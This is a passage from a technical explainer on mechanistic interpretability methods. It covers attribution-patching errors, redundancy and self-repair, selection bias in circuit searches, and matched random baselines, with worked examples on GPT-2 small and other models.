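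Such errors can make a search miss a head that belongs to the circuit. In GPT-2 small, head 11 in layer 4 is part of the known indirect-object circuit, and exact patching ranks it 7th of 144 heads. Attribution patching underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th. The one-step correction moves it up to 12th, so a search that keeps the top twenty heads would now include it, but one that keeps the top ten would still miss it.

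The second-order term can also help identify unreliable attribution scores. Dividing its size by the size of the attribution score gives a reliability score, and a value near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. In Pythia-410M, flagging every component above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those were that far off. The score is therefore better for choosing which components to recheck than for deciding which to discard.

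*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* patches a few components exactly and uses the measured errors to adjust the scores of the rest. This works because a few components account for most of the error and because each component's error is similar across prompts of the same task. That similarity also means that averaging over more prompts will not remove the error. If attribution patching underrates a head on one indirect-object sentence, it is likely to underrate that head on others.

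### How far a linear estimate reaches

Backpropagation multiplies the Jacobians of the layers in between, so the range over which a single layer's Jacobian stays accurate gives some idea of how large a patch the gradient can approximate. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, measured this in Llama 3.1 8B. They scaled the vector that one layer adds to the residual stream up or down by as much as 50%, then compared the next layer's actual response with its Jacobian's prediction. For changes below 10%, the prediction was off by about 5%.

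Removing the previous layer's output altogether is a change of 100%, ten times the range for which they give that figure. They also varied the input in only one direction and through only one layer, whereas the gradient for an early component passes through many. A patch to a single head is usually much smaller than a patch to a whole layer, which fits the typical errors that *When Attribution Patching Lies* reports for Pythia-410M:

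- 4.1% for attention heads
- 4.3% for neurons measured after their activation function
- 35.2% for neurons measured before it
- 45.4% for the whole residual stream.

Kramár and colleagues had already suggested exact patching for whole layers, partly because there are few enough of them to make it affordable.

The accuracy of gradient scores also depends on a component's depth. Early components have more of the network after them, so there are more places where their gradients can become inaccurate. In GPT-2 small, *When Attribution Patching Lies* estimated how quickly the curvature changes along a patch and found that the typical value was about 650 times higher in the first layer than in the last. Gemma 2 2B showed no steady decline across layers, so this pattern may not hold for every architecture.

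### Redundant components

Suppose two components produce a and b, and the output measure is

m = min(1, a + b).

The example uses m = min(1, a + b). On the clean prompt, a = b = 1, so m = 1. On the corrupted prompt, a = b = 0, so m = 0. Corrupting either a or b alone leaves m at min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, but corrupting both lowers it to 0.

The gradient on the clean prompt is 0 for both components because a + b = 2 is well inside the flat part of the function. Each component therefore gets a score of 0, which equals the effect of patching it alone. A search that keeps the top-scoring components would discard both, and confirming the scores with exact patching would not recover them. The second-order correction is also 0 because the function has no curvature there.

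Integrated gradients produce different scores if both inputs move together from 0 to 1. The sum reaches 1 at the halfway point, so the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5, so each component's score is (0 − 1) × 0.5 = −0.5. The two scores add up to −1, which is the effect of removing both components.

If only a changes while b stays at 1, the function is constant along the whole path, so a again gets a score of 0. *When Attribution Patching Lies* points out that EAP-IG changes everything at once, so its scores include interactions between components.

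| Intervention or score | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Exact effect of corrupting one input | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient score on the clean prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, one input moving | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, both inputs moving | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Exact effect of restoring one input in the corrupted run | +1 | +1 |
| Gradient score on the corrupted prompt | +1 | +1 |

All of these numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The zeros measure the effect of removing one component while leaving the other in place. The halves divide the joint effect between the two components. The ones measure whether each component would be enough on its own.

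A score of −0.5 doesn't show that the components are redundant, though. If the measure were m = (a + b)/2, integrated gradients would also give −0.5 to each component, but removing either one alone would now lower m by 0.5. Telling the two cases apart requires removing the components separately and together.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), describe such structures as logic gates. An OR gate, like the example above, works if any one of its inputs is present. An AND gate needs all its inputs, and an adder sums them. They argue that gradient methods based on noising miss every edge of an OR gate, and that those based on denoising miss every edge of an AND gate.

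A search that removes components one at a time, and keeps each removal if the output barely changes, does slightly better with an OR gate. In the example, it would remove a and then keep b, because the output would now depend on b. It would report only half of the mechanism, and which half would depend on the order of removal.

Chen and colleagues propose running the search in both directions, noising and denoising, and comparing the results. They label an edge OR if only denoising finds it, AND if only noising finds it, and adder if both do. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, removing one OR edge had little effect on the output, but this is weak evidence for the labels because noising had already missed those edges. There is stronger evidence in the fact that removing two AND edges into the same component did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two adder edges did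 considerably more. The labels depend on how many edges each search keeps. If one circuit is much larger than the other, some adder edges appear in only one of them and get the wrong label, so Chen and colleagues kept the two circuits the same size.

### Self-repair

In the example, b stays the same when a is removed. In real models, other components often change their outputs after an ablation and partly compensate for it, which researchers call self-repair. If a head directly adds 1.0 to the correct token's logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.4, changes in later components must have supplied the other 0.6.

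McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of the network during training. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect for individual heads in Pythia-1B over a million tokens of text. Many heads in the later layers showed it, but the repair was imperfect. The paper also found self-repair in other model families and sizes.

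Some of the compensation comes from components that normally lower the correct answer's logit. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, three "name mover" heads copy the correct name to the output, and two later "negative" heads lower its logit. When the name movers are removed, the negative heads have less to suppress, so they lower the logit less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair on this task to those two heads. Backup heads also contribute by paying more attention to the correct name when the name movers are removed and raising its logit themselves.

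Compensation may also be a by-product of how layers normally interact. Patrawala and colleagues found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. When they removed a layer's output in Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer's output switched from opposing the removed output to pointing in a similar direction, most strongly in the early layers. They caution that removing a layer's whole output puts the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use, and that the switch may have a separate cause.

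Self-repair affects both exact patching and gradients, because both measure the net result after later components have responded. The gradient includes responses proportional to a small change, but omits those that begin only after a large one. Suppose the measure is the sum of a head's output a and a backup that adds 0.75 × (0.8 − a) once a drops below 0.8. Removing the head lowers a from 1 to 0 and the measure from 1 to 0.6, a true effect of −0.4. At a = 1 the backup is inactive and the slope is 1, so the attribution score is −1. This overstates the effect of removing the head, though it is correct for the head's own contribution.

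### Ye's heroes and bloats

In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye also attributes the poor match between ablation and weight-gradient norms, the paper's only gradient score, to redundancy. The rank correlation averaged 0.72 across models trained from nine random seeds to reverse lists, and 0.27 across models trained from ten seeds to sort them. For sorting, it ranged from −0.18 to 0.64 between seeds, so the average describes few individual models well.

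Depth explains part of the mismatch. On sorting, the average gradient norm of a head was 0.139 in the first layer, 0.172 in the second, 0.093 in the third and 0.052 in the fourth. A ranking across the whole model therefore favours early heads regardless of what they do. Ye calls a component a "gradient bloat" if the norm ranks it at least six places higher than ablation does, and a "hidden hero" if the norm ranks it at least six places lower. Over the ten sorting models, the heads in the second layer included 21 bloats and one hero, while those in the last layer included 17 heroes and no bloats.

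Ye then removed the bloats from the sorting models, first one at a time and then together. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.1 percentage points per component when they were removed individually and by 43.8 points when they were removed together. Ye divides the second figure by the first and reports 14 times more damage than the individual results predict. But the joint drop should be compared with the sum of the individual drops, since it comes from removing several components. That sum would be 6.2 points for two components, giving a ratio of about 7, or 12.4 points for four, giving a ratio of about 3.5.

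Even at 3.5, the average suggests redundancy or self-repair, but not in every model. In one model, removing a single bloat loses 9 points on average, and removing them all together loses 14, less than twice as much. The definition of a bloat also lowers the figure for individual damage, 3.1 points, because Ye selected these components partly for having little effect when removed alone.

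## How picking the top scorers biases the result

An ordinary circuit search keeps the components with the highest scores, unlike Ye's search for bloats. So the scores of the components it keeps are probably too high, even if the scoring method is right on average.

Selection bias distorts results when researchers judge components by the same measure they used to choose them, or by a closely related one. In a circuit search, it can come from noise in the scores, a score that partly tracks something other than importance, choices the researcher makes during the search, and discarded prompts. Correcting for one of these sources often has no effect on the others.

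### Noise in the scores

A head's attribution score varies across prompt pairs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that even exact patching effects vary a great deal between prompts. They treat a component's importance as its average effect over all the prompts of a task, which a search can only estimate from a sample. The standard error is the typical size of the error in that estimate. If a head's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 logits across prompt pairs, averaging over 100 pairs gives a standard error of 0.5/√100 = 0.05 logits.

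Suppose that none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads has any average effect on the task, and that the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed. The highest of the 144 scores will then be about 2.6 standard errors above zero, and the next four about 2.3, 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9. The top five average about 2.2 standard errors, so these heads appear to move the logit difference by 0.11 on average. On 100 new prompt pairs, the errors will be different, and the expected average score for the same five heads is zero.

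Ranking heads by absolute score makes the bias slightly worse. The top five then average about 2.4 standard errors in the search, and their absolute scores still average 0.8 standard errors on new data because absolute values can't be negative. A fair test therefore uses signed scores on the new data and checks whether each head's score has the same sign as it did in the search.

The overstatement grows slowly with the size of the search. Among the roughly 32,000 edges of GPT-2 small, the top five would average 3.8 standard errors. Using four times as many prompts halves the standard error and so reduces the overstatement. The errors of real heads are correlated because the search scores them all on the same prompts, which usually makes the overstatement smaller than calculated.

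Economists call this effect the winner's curse. In an auction, the bidder with the highest estimate of an item's value wins, and that estimate is usually too high. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the average winning bid was $10.01.

In a real model some heads do have effects, so their scores shrink on new data without falling to zero. If the true effects also follow a normal distribution, with mean μ, a head with score y has an expected true effect of

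μ + λ(y − μ), where λ = (variance of true effects) / (variance of true effects + variance of noise).

Suppose the true effects have mean μ = 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. With a standard error of 0.05, λ is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0025) = 0.8, so a head that scores 0.30 has an expected true effect of 0.24. With only 25 prompt pairs, the standard error is 0.1 and λ is 0.5, so a head with the same score has an expected true effect of 0.15.

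The formula shrinks the largest scores too much if a few heads have far larger effects than the rest, which is common in circuits. A head that scores twenty standard errors above zero is unlikely to have been selected because of noise. Heads near the cut-off are more doubtful, and Méloux and colleagues point out that the selection step can turn small fluctuations in these heads' scores into large differences between circuits.

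### Testing on new prompts

A held-out split corrects for noise. The researcher chooses the heads on one set of prompts, fixes the list, and measures the effect of those heads on prompts that were not used to choose them.

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) studied heads that appeared to carry moral judgments in 14 models. They used 73 pairs of moral phrases to choose ten heads per model, then wrote new pairs for the test, because reusing the first set would have made the heads look more specific to morality than they are. They cite a 2009 paper by Kriegeskorte and colleagues on the same mistake in neuroscience, where it is called circular analysis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites another 2009 paper, by Vul and colleagues, which linked the mistake to implausibly large correlations between brain activity and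 behaviour.

The prompts used to choose the heads should have different sentence templates from the prompts used to test them, because a quirk of a shared template would affect both the choice and the test. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses three groups of prompts: one to choose the heads, one to compute the fixed vectors that replace their outputs, and one to measure the effect of the replacement. The groups share no names or templates, so neither the choice of heads nor the replacement vectors can benefit from the test examples.

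Splitting the data can also fail to provide new prompts for testing. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, searched Pythia-410M for heads that respond to how many Bs and Cs a prompt contains. They used separate batches for choosing and testing heads, but they acknowledge that in three of their four letter orderings the counts determine the prompt, so the test repeated the prompts from the search.

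A more informative test kept the heads fixed and changed the counts. Ablating the heads removed 66% to 92% of the model's response on the original counts, depending on the ordering, and 61% to 84% on the new ones. The smaller effect on the new counts may come partly from the change of counts rather than from selection bias, but most of the effect remained.

The main results of *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) concern one layer and one head, chosen after looking at 25 examples. One measure of the layer's effect was 0.044 on those examples and 0.057 on 55 held-out examples, so selection had not inflated it. A secondary result was no longer statistically significant on the held-out examples. The ranking used to choose the head could not be checked this way, because all its data had been used to make the choice.

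When prompts are scarce, researchers can split the data in half, choose heads on each half, and test them on the other. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) does this for heads that attend to particular letters. But its error estimates treat the chosen heads as fixed, so they leave out the uncertainty about which heads would have been chosen on another sample. To include that uncertainty, a researcher has to choose the heads again on each resampled dataset. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, use such resampling in the search itself to find edges with consistent scores.

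### Scores that track something else

New prompts expose errors that change from sample to sample, but not errors that affect a component on every sample. For example, attribution patching ranks head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small too low on the indirect-object task. The damage was small in this case, since the top twenty heads by attribution patching still included 19 of the true top twenty, according to *When Attribution Patching Lies*.

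Some errors affect whole classes of components. For instance, the weight-gradient norm tends to be larger in early layers. A component with large activations can get a high attribution score just because its activations change a lot, and MLP blocks that matter for every task will rank near the top of every list.

The choice of unit can also bias the result. On subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues found that the scores of MLP outputs were concentrated in the last two layers, while those of MLP activations were spread more evenly through the model. A search over MLP outputs will therefore return mostly late components, and on new data too.

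*Decision System Engineering* notes that when errors of this kind differ between candidates, the winner is partly selected for its bias. The shrinkage formula still applies, but the noise term has to include the variance of these fixed errors. Suppose that 144 heads have true effects with a standard deviation of 0.1, fixed errors with the same standard deviation, and a standard error of 0.05. On average:

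- the top head scores 0.40 in the search
- the same head scores 0.35 on new prompts
- its true effect is 0.18.

The score is about twice the true effect, but a researcher who compared only the first two figures would conclude that selection had caused little bias.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) makes the same point about decisions based on predictive models. A model can be stable and very accurate on past data but wrong about rare cases, and a search for the highest prediction then tends to pick those cases.

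In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) ranked heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text, by how much attention each head pays to the part of an image that a question is about. This isn't a gradient score, but the selection works the same way. Two random halves of the data shared 96 to 99 of the top 100 heads, but when they changed which tokens' attention they counted, a median of only 49 of the 100 heads stayed the same.

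They then blocked the chosen heads from attending to the image. For every set based on attention from the prompt's last token, at least one of its 20 random control sets reduced the model's accuracy measure by at least as much. The search had found the same heads each time, but there was no good evidence that the model needed them.

A matched control addresses this bias by comparing the chosen components with random ones that share the property suspected of inflating their scores, such as layer, type or activation size. For example, if late layers score highly regardless of the task, random heads from the same layers have the same advantage.

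### Testing many components at once

Researchers sometimes test each component separately and keep those with statistically significant effects. At the usual 5% threshold, a component with no effect has a one in twenty chance of passing. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) explains that the expected number of false positives is the number of tests times the threshold. For 144 heads with no effect, that is 144 × 0.05 = 7.2 false positives, enough to form a plausible circuit.

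*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates the problem on a copy of BERT, an older language model, that has random weights. It uses 300 sentences from film reviews to test whether many directions in each layer's activations correlate with the review being positive. Several directions pass the 5% significance threshold, although the network has learned nothing. These correlations are weak and would probably not survive a correction for the number of tests.

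The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 144 heads, the threshold becomes 0.05/144 = 0.00035, so a head's score must be about 3.6 standard errors from zero instead of 2. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, but it misses many real effects.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction instead limits the expected proportion of false positives among the heads that pass. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most k × 0.05/144, and keeps the first k heads. If 20 heads pass, about one of them may be a false positive. That is acceptable in an exploratory search, but not if the researcher then assigns a role to each head.

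A held-out split reduces the number of tests. If researchers chose ten heads using other data, they only have to correct for ten tests, and the Bonferroni threshold falls to about 2.8 standard errors.

Getting the ranking right is harder than showing that some heads have effects. Li and colleagues derive a bound that holds for the scores of all heads at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, no head's estimated score is further from its true average than

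ν √(2 ln(2H/δ) / n),

where H is the number of heads, n is the number of independent prompt pairs, and ν measures how much the scores vary between pairs. If the scores are normally distributed, ν is their standard deviation. For 144 heads and 95% confidence, the bound is about 4.2 standard errors, compared with 2.7 for a single head. The search is certain to have found the true top ten, at that level of confidence, if the tenth and eleventh true scores differ by more than twice the bound. With a standard error of 0.05 that means a gap of 0.42 logits. A search can succeed with a smaller gap, but the calculation shows why the edge of a circuit is so uncertain.

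Often the claim is about the circuit as a whole, and a single statistic is enough. The researcher fixes the ten heads, ablates them together on held-out prompts, and tests the resulting number. This test needs no correction for the 144 heads searched, but it doesn't support claims about individual heads. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) found that some of its five-head sets owed most of their effect to one head, while others depended on all five. It screened 18 combinations of model and task and found a cleanly selective set in 13. It also reports the other five, so readers can judge how often the search succeeds.

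Correcting for the number of tests does not fix a biased comparison. Liga and colleagues tested whether each head of Llama-3.2-1B had a larger effect on moral phrases than on neutral ones, and 442 of the 512 heads passed even after correction. Almost every head had a larger effect on the moral phrases, which differed from the neutral ones in sentence frame and answer words as well as content.

They removed this difference by dividing each head's effect by the total for all heads on that phrase. This left a subtler bias, because heads chosen for mattering on moral phrases will probably matter somewhat more on other moral phrases than on phrases about manners or prudence, even if they don't respond to morality as such. New data doesn't remove this advantage, so they also ran the search on the phrases about manners and prudence. In the main version of the prompts, which included the word "morally",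 the heads chosen on moral phrases had a share of the total effect that was 1.04 times as large on new moral phrases as on the others. For heads chosen on the other phrases, the matching ratio in favor of their own kind was 1.01. The two ratios are nearly equal, which suggests that the small preference for moral phrases came from the selection.

### Choices along the way

A circuit also depends on the researcher's choices: which prompts to use, how to corrupt them, which output measure to use, how to average the scores, and when to stop adding components. Méloux and colleagues varied several of these at once on a task in which GPT-2 small must complete a date with a later year, and got many different circuits.

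Trying several analyses and reporting the best raises the chance of a false positive. Two thresholds, three corruptions and two output measures make 12 possible analyses. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. Analyses of the same data are correlated, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

A held-out set doesn't protect against selection bias if the researcher uses it to choose among candidates, because it then becomes part of the search. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) ranks edges with EAP-IG on 500 prompts, measures faithfulness on the rest, and reports the smallest circuit that scores at least 0.85 on the latter. The threshold is a sensible stopping rule, but it guarantees that any reported circuit will score at least 0.85 on those prompts. The circuit's size is therefore the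 more informative result, and an unbiased estimate of its faithfulness would need a third set of prompts.

Picking the circuit with the best faithfulness score can lead to a worse circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran four search methods with 30 random seeds per task and compared pairs of the resulting circuits. In one group of EAP-IG circuits, faithfulness scores ranked 24.4% of pairs in the wrong order, judged by the circuits' behaviour on held-out prompts, when the ablation used values from other prompts. With mean ablation, the scores ranked 46.2% of pairs in the wrong order, though the circuits and their behaviour were the same.

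The choice of prompts affects how to interpret a drop in faithfulness. Suppose a circuit found on one wording of a task has a faithfulness of 0.90 on that wording and 0.70 on another. The drop of 0.20 suggests that the circuit is tied to its original wording. But if a circuit found on the second wording reaches only 0.72 there, most of the drop comes from that wording being harder to capture with a small circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports both differences and every value behind them, so readers don't have to rely on a selected few.

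The best protection is to fix the choices in advance. Liga and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses, prompts, answer words, sets of heads and what each possible result would mean before running any model on the new phrases. They labelled later analyses as exploratory. When there is no good reason to prefer one option, researchers can instead run them all and report the full range.

### An overlap produced by ties

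A choice that nobody notices can produce a finding. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. A typical prompt supplies proofs of p and of q and asks for a proof of "p and q". The proof rules are fixed, while the names and irrelevant premises vary at random.

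The main models have 8 layers with 128 heads each, 1,024 in all. Some are dense, meaning that all their weights can be used, and others are sparse, with a fixed share of the weights held at zero. Sheng and Fu extracted three kinds of graph from them:

- The core circuit is a compact set of attention outputs and MLP neurons that preserves the right prediction when everything else is ablated.
- The extended support graph also includes the components that read, route and write information around that computation.
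- The fixed-loss pruning graph is the smallest tested set that keeps the model's prediction error, or loss, within a chosen budget.

They find these graphs by learning which components to keep, rather than with attribution scores, but their final comparison still picks the top-ranked heads, as other searches do. To compare a dense model with one in which 75% of the weights are zero, they counted the selected connections running through each head, took the ten heads with the highest counts in each model, and calculated the Jaccard overlap between the two sets. They did this separately for prompts that both models solved and for near misses, with 16 combinations of task and graph in each group.

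| Comparison of the dense and 75% sparse models | Solved prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten heads, ties broken by listing order | 0.666 | 0.554 |
| Random sets drawn from the heads in those top tens | 0.199 | 0.185 |
| Top ten heads, ties broken at random | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| Top ten groups of connections | 0.163 | 0.142 |
| Random groups, all equally likely | 0.126 | 0.117 |
| Random groups, weighted by score | 0.155 | 0.137 |

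The two models share about eight of their ten heads, an overlap of 0.666, but this is weak evidence for a common circuit because most of the overlap came from how the code broke ties. Many heads had the same count, and the code took whichever came first in its list. The list has the same order for both models, so the code picked the same tied heads for both. When the code breaks ties at random, using the same graphs and counts, the models share only about one head in every two comparisons.

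A random baseline did not reveal the problem. Sets drawn at random from the heads that had made the top tens overlapped by only 0.199, so the original result looked highly significant (p < 0.001). But the tie rule had already shaped the lists the baseline started from, and a control has to repeat the selection to detect the effect of a selection rule.

The choice of baseline also matters for the groups of connections. On solved prompts, the overlap of 0.163 between the two models is significant against random groups drawn with equal probability (p = 0.040) but not against random groups weighted by score (p = 0.32). The weighted baseline accounts for some of the same groups scoring highly in both models, so it is the stricter test of whether the models share anything more specific.

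Sheng and Fu also adapted EAP-IG to score individual weights and added up the scores for each head. The resulting ranking of heads had no ties at the cut-off, and the overlap between the two models was 0.006, about what choosing at random from all 1,024 heads would give. But the scores were not just noise, because removing the 10,000 highest-scoring weights increased the loss more than removing matched random weights in 16 of 18 cases.

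Models with low overlap could still use the same mechanism. The heads within a layer are interchangeable before training, so the same computation could end up in heads with different numbers in each model. But the experiment does show that the 0.666 isn't evidence that the models share a circuit.

The type of graph and its threshold can change other conclusions too. Sheng and Fu compared models trained first on simple proofs and then on harder ones, models trained only on single-rule proofs, and models trained only on multi-rule proofs. All the models then had the same further training. The models that went from simple to hard proofs had the smallest core circuits, but their pruning graphs were the largest at the tightest loss budget and the second largest at every other budget. Sheng and Fu recommend that papers state which graph, extraction rule, threshold, tie-breaking rule and random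 baseline they used.

### Keeping only the prompts the model gets right

Researchers often discard the prompts on which a model gives the wrong answer, reasonably, since a circuit can't explain a behaviour that doesn't occur. This makes little difference on the indirect-object task, where GPT-2 small is almost always right. On harder tasks, however, the remaining prompts may be unusual, and the circuit then describes how the model behaves when it succeeds rather than how it behaves on the task as a whole.

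Filtering can also create patterns that don't exist in the full data. Suppose heads A and B are each active on half of the prompts, independently, and the model answers correctly when, and only when, at least one is active. Over all prompts, B is active half of the time whether or not A is. Among the correct answers, B is active every time A is not, because otherwise the answer would have been wrong. The filter produces this whole pattern, even though it looks as if B compensates for A. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox.

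Filtering makes a comparison less reliable if it removes more of one group than of another. In one of their searches, Liga and colleagues kept only the pairs on which a model preferred the intended answer. Depending on the model, that left 74% to 97% of the moral pairs but only 61% to 79% of the neutral ones. A difference between the two groups could partly reflect which neutral pairs remained.

A held-out split doesn't help if the researcher filters both halves in the same way. To address this, researchers can report how many prompts each rule removed for each model and condition, and repeat the analysis with a different rule. In Liga and colleagues' final test, five human raters chose which pairs to keep without seeing any model's answers, and they kept 227 of 242. A second filter depended on the models because it dropped pairs on which a model had almost no preference. Changing its threshold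 or including all the rated pairs still left the main result within the range the researchers had set in advance.

When a study covers several models, it should test them all on the same prompts. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* first filtered the prompts separately for each of four models, then repeated the search on the 3,076 examples that passed the filter for all four. The circuits still reached the faithfulness threshold and overlapped heavily with the original ones, so the result didn't depend on giving each model its own favourable prompts. The shared set still excluded prompts that any of the models got wrong, so the check doesn't show whether the result holds for those.

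## Comparing the selected components with matched random ones

Held-out prompts give a fairer estimate of a circuit's effect, but they don't show whether that effect is unusual. Suppose removing ten selected heads lowers the logit difference by 1.5. That is strong evidence if removing ten other heads lowers it by 0.1, but very weak evidence if the drop is 1.4. The researcher therefore needs a null baseline, the range of results the same measurement gives when there is no reason to expect a mechanism.

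The table lists six baselines, roughly from the easiest to beat to the hardest.

| Baseline | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random set of the same size | Removing any ten components does this much damage | The selected ones may be in more important layers |
| Same number from each layer | Any components from these layers do this much damage | They may be of a more powerful type |
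| Same layer and type | Any heads, or any neurons, from these layers do this much damage | They may simply be more active |
| Same layer, type and observable behaviour | Any components that look like these do this much damage | They may differ in a property nobody measured |
| Whole search on data without the effect | The search finds an equally good set when there is no effect | The effect may run through general-purpose components |
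| Whole search on randomised weights | The search finds an equally good set in an untrained network | Training may have produced structure unrelated to the task |

Each of the first four baselines adds a condition to the one before. The last two repeat the search where it should fail, so they test the search procedure more than the components it selected. A circuit can pass either of these two and still fail a layer-matched comparison.

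Matching components by type matters most when a search includes both heads and MLP blocks. In GPT-2 small, an MLP block has about 4.7 million weights, roughly 24 times as many as a head, which has about 197,000. If a circuit consists of nine heads and the first MLP block, comparing it with ten random heads mostly measures the block's effect. Each layer has only one MLP block, so the block has no matched replacement and the researcher has to test the nine heads separately.

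Another simple baseline uses components from elsewhere in the same ranking. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* compared removing its top-20 circuit with removing other rank bands and sampled sets. In four models, removing the circuit reduced faithfulness to between 0.01 and 0.06, while removing the best rank bands and samples left it between 0.58 and 0.76. The EAP-IG ranking therefore contains information about which connections matter, but the comparison doesn't show whether they matter specifically for animacy.

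### Counting how often a random set does as well

To turn a baseline into a test, the researcher draws B control sets and measures each one in exactly the same way as the selected set. If k of them do at least as well, the Monte Carlo p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1).

The ones added to the numerator and denominator count the selected set as one of the draws, which it would be if the null hypothesis were true. If none of 20 random draws does as well as the selected set, the p-value is therefore 1/21, or about 0.048, rather than zero. The smallest possible p-value with B random draws is 1/(B + 1), which is about 0.09 for ten draws and 0.001 for 1,000.

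The p-value is the probability that a set drawn at random in the same way as the controls would do at least this well, not the probability that the circuit is an accident. It is uninformative on the prompts used for the search, because the selection guarantees that the top five heads beat any other five there.

The random draws should exclude the selected components, because otherwise the control sets can contain part of the circuit. This matters most with layer matching, which leaves few heads to choose from. If a circuit includes three of the 12 heads in a layer, a random draw of three from that layer contains 0.75 of them on average. This overlap raises the baseline and can make a real circuit look ordinary. The heads within each control set should also be distinct, since drawing one strong head three times would distort the baseline too.

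### An audit of head ablation in GPT-2 small

Huang applied these controls to the copying task. Huang selected heads by ablating them one at a time rather than with gradients, but the later steps were the same as in a gradient search.

The first problem was in the code that removed the heads. Each head in GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers. The model joins the outputs of a layer's 12 heads into a list of 768 numbers and multiplies the list by a matrix to get the vector it adds to the residual stream. To remove one head, the code has to set that head's 64 numbers to zero before the multiplication. An existing program that Huang audited zeroed 64 numbers after the multiplication, when each number already contained contributions from all 12 heads.

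Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the two versions had a correlation of only 0.057, and their top fives had no head in common. The faulty version still produced a ranking that looked normal. A random control might not have exposed the fault, because some slices of the mixed output presumably matter more than others. Huang's corrected program includes tests that check directly whether it zeroes the requested head and leaves the rest of the matrix's input unchanged.

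The second problem was using accuracy as the measure. GPT-2 small gets 99.5% of the copying prompts right, so a head can make the model much less confident without changing many answers. Huang's comparison task was adding two numbers from 1 to 20, on which the model scores 0.0% in this format, so accuracy cannot fall. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct continuation, which can fall on both tasks. It averaged −0.83 nats (natural-log units) on copying and −7.44 on arithmetic.

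Huang then split 200 copying prompts in half, ranked all the heads on the first half, and kept the five whose removal lowered the log-probability most. The ranking on the held-out half was nearly identical, with a rank correlation of 0.974. For each control, Huang drew five heads 1,000 times. The table shows the average drop per head on the held-out prompts and the range containing the middle 90% of the draws. Huang repeated the whole procedure on DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2.

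| Heads removed | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Five selected heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random heads | 0.029 (−0.033 to 0.113) | 0.080 (−0.026 to 0.231) |
| Layer-matched heads | 0.051 (0.001 to 0.098) | 0.054 (−0.017 to 0.128) |

A drop of 0.412 nats cuts the probability of the right word by about a third. None of the 1,000 draws in either control for GPT-2 small produced a drop that large, which gives p = 0.001 for both.

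The first comparison understates the gap because Huang left the selected heads in the pool for the random draws. The 144 heads average 0.029 nats each, or about 4.2 in total, and the five selected heads account for 2.1 of that. Half of the baseline therefore comes from the heads under test, and without them it would be about 0.015. Huang did exclude them from the pool for the layer-matched draws. If they had stayed in that pool, an average draw would have included almost one of the five, and the baseline would have been about 0.12 instead of 0.051.

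All these figures are averages of single-head effects. Huang measured each head once and drew the control sets from the stored results, so 1,000 draws take almost no extra compute. But these averages don't measure the effect of removing the five heads together, and they would miss heads that compensate when another is removed.

To test whether the five heads were specific to copying, Huang subtracted the drop on arithmetic from the drop on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, compared with 0.011 for random heads (p = 0.078). These figures imply that the drop on arithmetic was about 0.27 nats after removing one of the selected heads and about 0.02 after removing a random head, so the selected heads matter for both tasks. Huang had committed to one larger run with 500 examples per task, whatever the result. In that run, removing the selected heads still hurt copying more than removing random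 ones, but the difference between tasks shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, by contrast, the difference between tasks was 0.492 nats (p = 0.001).

The positions of the five heads in GPT-2 small are also evidence that they aren't the copying mechanism. With layers numbered from 0, three are in layer 0 (heads 0, 7 and 10), one is in layer 1 (head 3) and one is in layer 11 (head 0). Wang and colleagues placed the model's induction heads in layers 5 and 6 and its previous-token heads in layers 2 and 4, so the selected set includes none of them. One likely reason is that the model has several induction heads, so the others can still copy when one is missing, while everything later in the model depends on layer 0. Huang doesn't claim that the five heads perform induction, but anyone who stopped at p = 0.001 could easily have called them the induction circuit.

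### When same-layer draws mislead

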